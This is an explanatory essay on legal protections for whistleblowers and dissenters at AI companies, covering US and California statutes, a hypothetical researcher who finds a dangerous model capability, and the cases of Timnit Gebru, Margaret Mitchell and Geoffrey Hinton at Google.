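# Whistleblowing and public dissent by AI company staff: who bears the risk, and how the law should protect them

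## What whistleblowing means in an AI company, and what the law protects by default

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's workplace to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. At AI companies, the people in a position to do this are often engineers and researchers who have seen how a model behaves in tests or how managers handled an earlier warning. A researcher who sends unpublished test results to a regulator, for example, is blowing the whistle. Public dissent is open criticism of an employer or its industry, such as an essay arguing that the whole industry is moving too fast, and it need not reveal anything confidential. Either can lead to retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or blacklisting.

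Between 2020 and 2026, disputes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's exit from Google to OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers drew public attention to whistleblowing and dissent at AI companies. The people involved ranged from famous scientists to contract data labellers. Their cases raise the questions of whether speaking out is safer for senior and wealthy researchers than for junior or marginalised staff, and which legal protections would change that.

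The usual argument for protecting insiders is that they are better placed than a regulator to notice a danger. Ganz and Koch (2026) make this argument in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, reasoning that AI develops quickly and few people outside the companies understand it. They cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. The comparison only partly applies to AI because, unlike fraud, much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

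### The possible audiences

An employee with a concern will often start with a manager. Raising concerns is the job of safety researchers and of red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses; lawyers call this duty speech. If the manager does nothing, the board of directors can overrule the executives, though a junior employee may have no way to reach the board. Outside the company, a regulator or a state attorney general may have the power to investigate, and members of Congress can hold hearings and write laws.

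A third-party disclosure is one made to a private outsider, such as a journalist or a safety organisation. An outside expert can judge whether a technical worry has substance but cannot compel the company to act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch runs, offers a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Information given to the press reaches the public at once, including the company's competitors and anyone who might misuse it.

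A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it says, who receives it and who makes it. If it fails any of these tests, the US default of at-will employment applies.

### At-will employment and its exceptions

Under at-will employment, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A whistleblower therefore needs a specific law that forbids the dismissal, and no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead legislated one sector at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws covering nuclear energy (1978), the federal government (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*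 sets out whom each federal statute protects. No such statute is specific to AI companies, although a bill is before Congress.

State courts have made their own exception, under which an employer generally may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, guidance for California employers, warns that firing an employee for reporting certain violations of law would probably be unlawful on this ground even without a statute. Reports that improve public safety often qualify too. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the outcome depends so much on how a particular court reads particular facts that even a lawyer often cannot tell an employee in advance whether the exception will apply.

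Most frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are headquartered in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute matters most to their staff. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. It protects employees who turn out to be wrong, provided their belief was reasonable. It covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or a public body conducting an investigation or hearing.

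Section 1102.5 protects employees even when reporting is part of their job, so an AI company cannot defend retaliation against a safety evaluator by arguing that she was only doing her work. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, and those whom the company only suspects of having made a disclosure or of being about to make one. However, the civil penalty is capped at $10,000 per employee for each violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls that sum meagre compared with a large AI developer's revenue and suggests that deterrence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the employee's own lawsuit for damages.

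Two limits of the section matter more than the penalty. The Institute reads the section as excluding contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The section also covers only violations of law, so a serious danger that breaks no rule falls outside it, however good the evidence.

### Securities law

Two federal statutes written to address financial misconduct can apply indirectly to AI companies. The whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1514A* (2022), covers companies that have publicly registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or fraud against shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress,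 a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who wins a retaliation claim gets the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and legal costs. No employment agreement can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects Google staff who report fraud because Google's parent company is publicly traded. Staff of a privately held developer generally lack this protection until the company registers or lists its shares. In June 2026, OpenAI submitted preliminary papers for a possible stock market listing, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential draft does not by itself bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a completed listing would.

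The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money on a stricter condition. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but only if they reported a possible securities violation to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happened. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property investment company Digital Realty Trust, told senior management about suspected securities violations and, by his account, lost his job soon afterwards. In 2018, the ABA Journal reported, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him from retaliation because he had not gone to the SEC.

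SEC Rule 21F-17 also prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has used the rule against a privately held company, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so employees cannot sue under it.

### Trade secrets

A technical warning about an AI model may contain trade secrets, which are information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. Disclosing them wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit and sometimes to prosecution. Since 2016, the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* has given whistleblowers immunity. An individual faces no civil or criminal liability under trade secret law for a disclosure made in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney,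 "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, and court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, and an employer that doesn't cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that employee.

The immunity protects an employee from a lawsuit over the secret, but not from being fired. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, so a company could argue that it fired a whistleblower for how she handled documents and not for her report. It is hard to predict how a court would separate the two, but an employee has a stronger legal position if she can make the report without attaching model designs or training methods.

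AI companies have a real interest in keeping some information secret. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a firm obtain a rival's methods by hiring one well-informed employee. Publishing details of a dangerous capability might also help someone reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to require that disclosures go to a secure recipient, but weaker reasons to protect only reports of illegal conduct, since a government office can keep a report about a lawful danger secret as easily as one about a crime.

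### A dangerous model and no broken law

Suppose a researcher works in San Francisco as an employee of a privately held frontier AI company. Her tests show that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around the safeguards), the company's new model gives highly effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Institute for Law & AI uses much the same example. The company knows the result, makes no false statement about it, and releases the model anyway. Assume that no law forbids the release, and set aside for now any statute written specifically for AI.

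She tells her manager. Section 1102.5 covers reports to managers, but she is reporting a danger, not a violation of law, so the company may dismiss her unless a court finds that doing so offends public policy. Writing to the board would not improve her position. Going to the state attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, would not help either, because her report still doesn't describe a violation. It would also expose her to a claim over any trade secrets in the report, since the trade-secret immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. The attorney general, moreover, has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law.

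The SEC has no securities violation to investigate. Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect her if she writes to her senator, since the company is private and she alleges no fraud. None of these statutes covers disclosure to a safety organisation or a newspaper. Ganz and Koch describe legal protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States and advise legislators against attempting it, although international best practice allows it where the public danger is urgent or grave.

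These statutes therefore leave her as exposed to dismissal if she tells her manager as if she tells a reporter. Telling a reporter is riskier because of contract and trade secret law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the same general pattern, in which existing statutes and court-made rules mostly cover reports of legal violations. California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026 and protects certain safety staff who report some catastrophic risks.

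Whistleblower law can protect people who report a danger even when no one has broken the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, list statutes that do this. Railroad workers are protected when they report "a hazardous safety or security condition", and federal employees when they report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar standard for employees generally, so the same researcher, doing the same tests in Chicago, could invoke it.

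The employee's legal position could change if the company told the public and its investors that testing had found nothing serious. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) considers a similar case, involving cyberattacks rather than weapons, and concludes that it would be highly uncertain whether the company's conduct was illegal and doubtful whether the employee had legal recourse. But she needs only a reasonable belief that the company violated the law, and a false statement to investors might give her grounds for one. If it does, her protection depends partly on whom she tells.

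| Audience | Protection if she reasonably suspects a violation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, or colleague with power to correct the problem | Section 1102.5; Sarbanes-Oxley for fraud at a listed company | No Dodd-Frank protection for an internal report alone |
| Board of directors | Probably section 1102.5, if directors count as having authority over her | The section does not name boards |
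| State or federal agency | Section 1102.5; trade-secret immunity | She must disclose any trade secret in confidence |
| SEC | The same, and Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank requires a securities violation and a written report before the retaliation |
| Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley for fraud at a listed company; section 1102.5 for evidence to a public inquiry | A private letter about a private company may fall outside both |
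| Outside safety organisation | None under these statutes | NDA and trade secret law still apply |
| Press | None under these statutes | NDA and trade secret law still apply |

The default rules therefore favour an employee who can describe a danger as a fraud. That takes legal advice, and the trade-secret immunity allows her to consult an attorney in confidence about reporting a suspected violation. An employee who can pay for a good lawyer, or find one who will work for free, is more likely to see that a safety problem is also a securities problem. None of these provisions protects public dissent. An essay criticising the company does not report a violation to a listed recipient, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not a private employer.

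### How an employer can make speech costly

Dismissal is the most visible penalty, but much of the pressure on AI staff comes from arrangements in place before anyone speaks. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information, and new staff often sign one when they are hired. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees can be sure of that beforehand. Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even where the lawsuit would fail. Sarbanes-Oxley overrides any agreement that waives its protections, whereas section 1102.5 prohibits a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting and does not mention contracts. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that similar language in an early version of SB 53 would cover an NDA written for one individual.

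An NDA still allows staff to dissent publicly if they give no secrets away, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts.

Equity makes it more expensive for employees to leave. Ganz and Koch, relying on self-reported data, put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees lose unvested equity if they leave before a set date, so dismissal alone takes it away. Vested equity is shares or options they have already earned, but in 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign broad agreements or lose even that. Ganz and Koch think a whistleblower who wins in court could probably recover lost equity under existing case law, but the statutes do not expressly provide for it. An employee who has already sold a large holding can more easily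 wait for that judgment than one whose first shares have not yet vested.

Retaliation through references is harder to trace. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an unenthusiastic reference from a former manager can keep someone from being hired at several of them. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee for whistleblowing in an earlier job. That helps people the new employer has already hired, but an applicant who never gets an interview has little evidence to show a court.

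Foreign staff may also depend on the job for their right to live in the country. US immigration rules have generally given dismissed workers on sponsored visas such as the H-1B, a common permit for skilled staff, up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. This is less abrupt than Ganz and Koch suggest when they write that dismissal will lead to revocation of the visa, but it is still short compared with the time a legal claim takes. A Sarbanes-Oxley complainant, for example, must normally give the Department of Labor 180 days to decide before taking the case to a federal court, and by then a dismissed researcher without a new sponsor may be pursuing it from abroad.

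## Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google, 2020 to 2021

In the autumn of 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen researchers who studied how AI systems affect people. By the end of February 2021 neither worked there. Their dispute with the company began over a research paper about risks that involved no violation of law, so the whistleblower statutes described above gave them little protection. The dispute soon came to include discrimination, for which employees have more legal protection but must still prove why the company acted.

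Mitchell had formed the team in late 2017. Gebru, who grew up in Ethiopia and came to the United States as a refugee, joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already well known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT showing that commercial software for detecting gender from photographs was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she was the first Black woman to work at Google as a research scientist.

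Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, recounts several earlier clashes with management. In one, Gebru and a colleague warned Jeff Dean, the head of research, that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After the man lost his job, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own lawyers. They did so well before anyone objected to Gebru's research, and the matter went no further. Google has said that it began investigating as soon as it received reports about the man.

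### The paper on large language models

In September 2020 about 40 Google staff met to discuss the future of large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict words, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru approached Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two began a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), surveyed existing research and reported no new experiments.

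They first warned about energy use, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the communities most exposed to climate change would benefit least from the models. They also warned that text from the internet over-represents people who already dominate online discussion, so a model picks up their prejudices, and that companies were collecting too much text for anyone to document. Another concern was that researchers were putting a lot of effort into models that manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning. Readers still take fluent text as meaningful, which could help extremists produce propaganda easily or make a mistranslation believable. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in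 Hebrew.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers weigh these costs before building a model and gather only as much data as they could document. It did not accuse Google of an offence, but it was commercially awkward. It mentioned BERT, a Google model used in the company's search engine, more than a dozen times. Mitchell nevertheless expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submission called it "middle of the road".

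### The order to retract, and Gebru's exit

Management knew about the paper early. When Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, he replied that he would learn from reading it. Her manager, Samy Bengio, approved it, and the authors submitted it to a conference.

On November 19, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia did not say who had objected. She gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not hand over. By Gebru's account, the criticisms included treating topics "casually" and painting too bleak a picture. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm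 that she had withdrawn it or removed the names.

On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had had time to prepare her team. The second email went to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She described the order to retract the paper as the silencing of a marginalised voice, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

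Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip and learned the news from a member of her team.

Google has always called this a resignation. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," Dean wrote to staff. Gebru says that Google fired her. Neither side disputes that she set conditions and spoke of leaving. According to Alabama Public Radio, she had said that if Google refused, she would talk to her manager about "a last date". The label matters because an employee who resigns usually finds it harder to claim retaliation. Google's response was closer to dismissing Gebru than to accepting her notice, because she had proposed to leave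 later, after a handover, and Google ended her job at once, citing her conduct as the reason for the hurry.

Dean gave two reasons for rejecting the paper. It was shared for review a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and it left out newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues disputed both reasons. *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022) contains the letters with which the two later resigned from the team. In it, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, cited an analysis by Google staff which found that nearly half of papers were approved a day or less before the deadline. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality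 of the literature review. The draft already had 128 references, and the conference's reviewers later accepted it. Dean may well have stated the two-week rule correctly, but if Google waived it for so many other papers, the rule does not explain why this one was rejected.

It remains unclear who wanted the paper withdrawn. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as the work came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected rivalry with Google teams that did similar work and had closer ties to the company's products. Google said its managers had explained so little to Gebru partly because they feared she would spread their comments around the company.

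### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell was confident that sexism and racism had played a part in Gebru's exit, and she looked for evidence. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script to retrieve her notes on incidents she considered discriminatory from her work email. She also criticised Google publicly. When its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met leaders of historically Black colleges in January, she suggested in a tweet that Google had alienated Black women and was trying to "find more Black people to like you" (quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021).

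Google suspended Mitchell that month and said she had triggered an internal security system. She was locked out of her email and calendar for five weeks, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Google fired her on February 19, saying a review had confirmed several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration" of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell tweeted that Google was punishing the team for the trauma Gebru's firing had caused. Her lawyers said the company had dismissed her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

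Both accounts could be true. Mitchell may have copied material she had no right to take, and Google may have punished a public critic more severely than it would have punished someone else. Her case shows a practical difficulty with retaliation claims, because the evidence is usually on the employer's systems and an employee who collects it may give the employer a separate reason to dismiss her. Google described the documents only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained trade secrets. If they did, any claim under section 1102.5 would have been weaker.

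On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure, but it released no findings. Dean apologised for how he had handled the matter, and the company promised to tie executives' pay to diversity goals and to double the number of human resources staff who work on retention.

### What the two women lost and kept

Both women lost their Google salaries and, under the usual terms, any unvested equity. Gebru also did not get the handover period she had asked to work. She contrasted her treatment with the large payments companies make to people accused of gross misconduct. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that one executive, whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment, left Google with a $90 million exit package.

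The AI Whistleblower Initiative records in its case study *Timnit Gebru* that anonymous accounts abused and harassed Gebru online. A small group of academics unconnected to her or Google dismissed her work as "advocacy" and "identity politics". After leaving Google in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton ranked her concerns below his own.

Gebru's standing in the field survived, and more people came to know her work. By mid-December 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai with questions. She received job offers, but told Simonite that she could not imagine working in the industry any time soon. Instead, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with more than $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. That money supports the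 institute's research and staff, so it is weak evidence of what she earned or lost.

When Mitchell left, Google publicly accused her of taking confidential data, and any future employer could read the accusation. It did not end her career, and later in 2021 she joined Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models.

A draft of the paper obtained by VentureBeat listed three other Google researchers as authors alongside Mitchell, but their names are missing from the published version. According to its acknowledgements, seven people did the work and some had to remove their names because their employer required it. Gebru, who no longer had a Google job to protect, appeared under her own name, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". When Bender gave MIT Technology Review the draft in December, she asked it not to identify the Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. Bender,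 who had tenure, spoke on the record and said the affair underscored the value of academic freedom.

Some senior staff left over the affair or soon after it. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned in protest at Gebru's treatment, and Bengio moved to Apple after 14 years. Hanna stayed until February 2022, as did Dylan Baker, an engineer who had come to Google through a lower-paid, fixed-term programme for new graduates. Both then joined DAIR. Gebru had by then raised the money to create jobs for them, and they might otherwise have found it harder to leave.

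### Fear among colleagues

A source familiar with Google's work on AI ethics told VentureBeat that the dismissal had left staff from under-represented groups worried that if they pushed too hard, colleagues would see them as hostile and file complaints to force them out. She spoke of "genuine unsafety" and a "deep sense of fear". Gebru also worried about her team and said in December that her main concern was making sure Google did not retaliate against the people supporting her.

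That month the team wrote to Pichai to demand her reinstatement. They also asked to stop reporting to Kacholia, in whom they had "lost trust", according to Fortune (2020). They warned that companies sometimes use reorganisations to move outspoken workers into new roles under new managers. In February Google placed the team and several others under another vice president, Marian Croak. One of VentureBeat's sources thought the merger was sensible and said that managers had discussed it before Gebru left, so the timing alone does not show that it was a reprisal.

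Some colleagues had been wary of Gebru. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided her or certain technical subjects because they did not want to be drawn into arguments about race and gender. Gebru accepted that one such argument had become heated but thought it was productive because it forced attention to how women at Google were treated.

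These are the impressions of a few people, most of them anonymous, and Google's data could not confirm or refute them. Hanna recalled an executive saying at a meeting about the annual staff survey that Google Research could not publish even an estimate of Black women's dissatisfaction, because it employed so few that the figure might identify them.

### Proposals for protecting researchers

On December 1, the day before her exit, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on regulation to protect ethical AI researchers, "similar to whistleblower protection". Her reason was that nobody could trust research in the field while companies censored and intimidated the people doing it (Kahn, 2020, *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*). Later that month, Sonia Katyal, a Berkeley law professor who had studied whistleblower law and AI,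 told VentureBeat that the existing protections were "totally insufficient".

In March 2021, Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees that grew out of a 2018 protest, published an open letter asking Congress and state legislatures for protections that would let researchers and other tech workers "call out harmful technology when they see it", as quoted by Whistleblower Network News. The group also wanted academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited, and to decline sponsorship from companies that retaliated against researchers. The conference that published the paper had already suspended Google's sponsorship. The Dissenter's *Google Employees Demand Whistleblower Protections After Retaliation Against AI Researchers* adds that the letter urged potential recruits to turn Google down. A week before the letter, a national commission on AI chaired by Google's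 former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had also recommended that the government protect workers who raise concerns about irresponsible AI development.

Brown's *Ex-Google researcher* summarises three proposals that Gebru made at a conference at MIT later that year. She called for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers, anti-discrimination laws, and stronger labour law so that AI researchers could organise against projects they thought wrong. She argued that anti-discrimination laws were needed because people from marginalised groups are often the ones who see a harm coming and raise it forcefully.

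A whistleblower statute limited to violations of law would not have covered the paper. Even a statute covering serious dangers would fit awkwardly, because biased text and carbon emissions are diffuse harms and such laws do not usually name academic conferences as recipients of disclosures. The Walkout letter's phrase, "harmful technology", is broader still, and a legislature would have to decide which harms count and who may hear about them.

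Discrimination law comes closer to covering Gebru's case. Federal and California law forbid employers to punish staff for opposing discrimination, and part of her email to the mailing list opposed it. Retaliation would be hard to prove, though, because Google could answer that it objected to her conduct as a manager and not to her complaint.

The main federal labour statute protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, so it probably did not cover Gebru or Mitchell. On the day of Gebru's exit, the National Labor Relations Board filed a complaint against Google on behalf of workers who had lost their jobs after helping to organise protests. A manager in Gebru's position probably could not have sought the same help from the Board.

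In April 2021 some founding editors of a new journal of AI ethics made a more modest proposal that addressed Gebru's request to Kacholia. They proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that corporate laboratories set up internal channels for whistleblowers. Disclosure would have made it harder to suppress a paper through an anonymous memo, though it would not have saved anyone's job.

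### Ifeoma Ozoma and the Silenced No More Act

California changed its law in 2021, though the campaign began at Pinterest rather than Google. Ifeoma Ozoma, a public policy manager at Pinterest, quit in 2020 after raising concerns about racial and gender discrimination (Dave, 2021). She had signed an NDA. A 2018 state law allowed workers in her position to speak about sex discrimination despite such agreements, but it did not cover race. "You often can't separate those different characteristics," Mariko Yoshihara of the California Employment Lawyers Association told dot.LA. A Black woman who described both kinds of discrimination could therefore still be liable for what she said about race.

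Ozoma helped draft and co-sponsored a bill to close the gap, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), better known as the Silenced No More Act. The governor signed it on October 7, 2021, and it applies to agreements made from January 1, 2022. According to JD Supra, it changes two parts of California law.

The first concerns settlements. Once someone has filed a claim in court or with a government agency, a settlement cannot stop them from disclosing facts about the harassment, discrimination or related retaliation they alleged. The 2018 law had applied this rule mainly to claims based on sex. The Act extended it to other grounds such as race, disability and age, according to Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. People can disclose these facts whether or not their claim has merit, according to SGR Law's *California Senate Bill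 331* (2021). The parties can still keep the amount paid secret.

The second concerns agreements that employers ask staff to sign to get or keep a job, receive a raise or bonus, or collect severance pay. An NDA or non-disparagement agreement of this kind must not take away the right to disclose information about unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination, and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful.

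The Act therefore frees employees to speak about illegal conduct, mostly the kind that one employee commits against another. Under it, a company could not use a severance agreement to stop someone in Gebru's position from describing racial discrimination. It could still forbid her to reveal confidential test results about a dangerous but lawful model, or to call the company reckless for releasing it. The Act also applies only to contracts, and other laws determine whether an employer may dismiss someone for speaking. Gebru welcomed the Act in a *Guardian* article and wrote that it "needs to be universal".

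### Who notices harms, and who pays for naming them

Gebru's second proposal rests on the claim that marginalised staff notice certain harms sooner and face worse consequences for naming them. Good evidence supports the first part of this claim when the harm falls on their own group. Buolamwini, a Ghanaian American student, noticed that face-detection software worked less well on Black people before she and Gebru measured the problem. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a young Nigerian-Canadian programmer, was on a team at the start-up Clarifai that found the company's filter for nudity and violence was more likely to flag images of people of colour.

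But experience of discrimination is neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing such harms. Mitchell, who is white, noticed at Microsoft in 2015 that an image-captioning system described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". Gebru spent part of her doctorate predicting the make-up of neighbourhoods from the cars in street photographs, and said she "wasn't thinking about surveillance" in a class where she learned to detect people in images. She questioned the crime data she had used only after journalists reported racial bias in software that courts used to predict reoffending. Several of the warnings in the language model paper, such as the one about energy, came from earlier research that anyone in the field could have read. The claim applies best to bias in products, and less to dangers that would affect everyone.

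The second half is harder to test because nobody can rerun the dispute with a different author. Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, told Alabama Public Radio that he did not believe the company would have treated a white man the same way. Gebru recalled that when she wanted to become a manager, senior staff asked whether she knew that she could be fired. None of the other new managers she spoke to had been asked this. Other researchers told Simonite that they could usually work through managers' objections to a paper. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, and likened their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". Carlini kept his job, but the comparison with Gebru is suggestive rather than close, because he had not made staying conditional on anything and Google was already under scrutiny for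 its treatment of her when he wrote.

Other facts suggest that the paper's subject caused the dispute. Dean noted that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her co-authors, and the one it objected to was about a commercially important technology. Google fired Mitchell too, so race alone cannot explain both exits, though Mitchell was also a woman who had complained about sexism and had supported a Black colleague. Most likely, the topic started the dispute and Gebru's record of complaints about discrimination made managers less willing to negotiate. If so, she did suffer more for having spoken up before, and she had more reason than most to speak up. Two cases cannot show how common this is, and the statistical research on status and retaliation is a better guide.

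Gebru was not a junior employee, but her rank alone did not protect her. She co-led a team, knew the head of research and had an international reputation, and she lost her job within a day of sending two emails. Her rank may even have helped Google, which justified her immediate removal by citing the standards it expected of a manager. She also had less power than her fame suggested, since Bengio, Kacholia and Dean were all above her in the hierarchy. She had written to the mailing list that "the only things that mean anything at Google are levels."

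Gebru's reputation helped her more after she left, when it brought her signatures, press attention and foundation money. In May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, a Black woman whose work at Google had received far less notice. They also said they stood with "countless others" who had been in similar situations without "this level of visibility and support". Two weeks after her exit, Gebru had told NPR (2020) that her story was not unique and was getting attention because she "didn't stay quiet".

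## Geoffrey Hinton's departure and the dispute over who had taken the risk

Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google throughout its disputes with Gebru and Mitchell. On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, was leaving so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked for about 50 years on neural networks, computer systems loosely modelled on the brain, and had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. His warning that AI might wipe out humanity made headlines around the world. Within days, women who had lost their jobs at Google asked why he had not spoken up for them.

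### A well-paid decade at Google

Hinton has said openly that he joined Google for the money. In a 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he had a son with learning difficulties and needed several million dollars to be sure his son would never be homeless. He could not earn that much as an academic, and the online course he taught to raise money made none. He and two students therefore set up a company around their image-recognition work and auctioned it. Google bought it for $44 million and Hinton joined in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). He was a vice president and engineering fellow when he left, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He recalled that Google had let him do pretty much what he liked.

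Hinton's explanations for leaving differ in emphasis. DW reported that on the day of the news he wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He gave Lazarus (2023) three reasons in *The godfather of AI*: he was finding technical work harder at his age, people would believe his praise of Google more readily if he no longer worked there, and anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent. In the 2025 interview he said he had mainly wanted to retire, and had timed his exit so that he could talk freely at an MIT Technology Review conference.

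Hinton said that Google had not tried to silence him and had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety in whatever way he chose. He held back because it felt wrong to say things that would damage his employer, "even if you could get away with it". His reason was loyalty rather than fear of punishment, so a law against retaliation would probably not have led him to speak sooner.

Korn reports in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* that Hinton told CNN he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". His warning was closer to public dissent, since he revealed nothing confidential and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. He defended the company, telling Lazarus that it had held back its chatbots until Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI forced it to compete.

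### The Google Walkout organisers

Meredith Whittaker, one of Hinton's sharpest critics, left Google in very different circumstances. She founded Google's Open Research group and, in 2017, co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI. The same year she began organising colleagues against Project Maven, a contract under which Google built machine vision for US military drones.

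In November 2018 she helped lead the Google Walkout. About 20,000 employees, one in five, stopped work after the press reported that Google had given generous exit packages to executives accused of sexual misconduct. They demanded an end to forced arbitration, which had kept victims' claims out of court. According to a 2019 article by the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, Google dropped the requirement for sexual harassment complaints within days and scrapped it entirely the following February.

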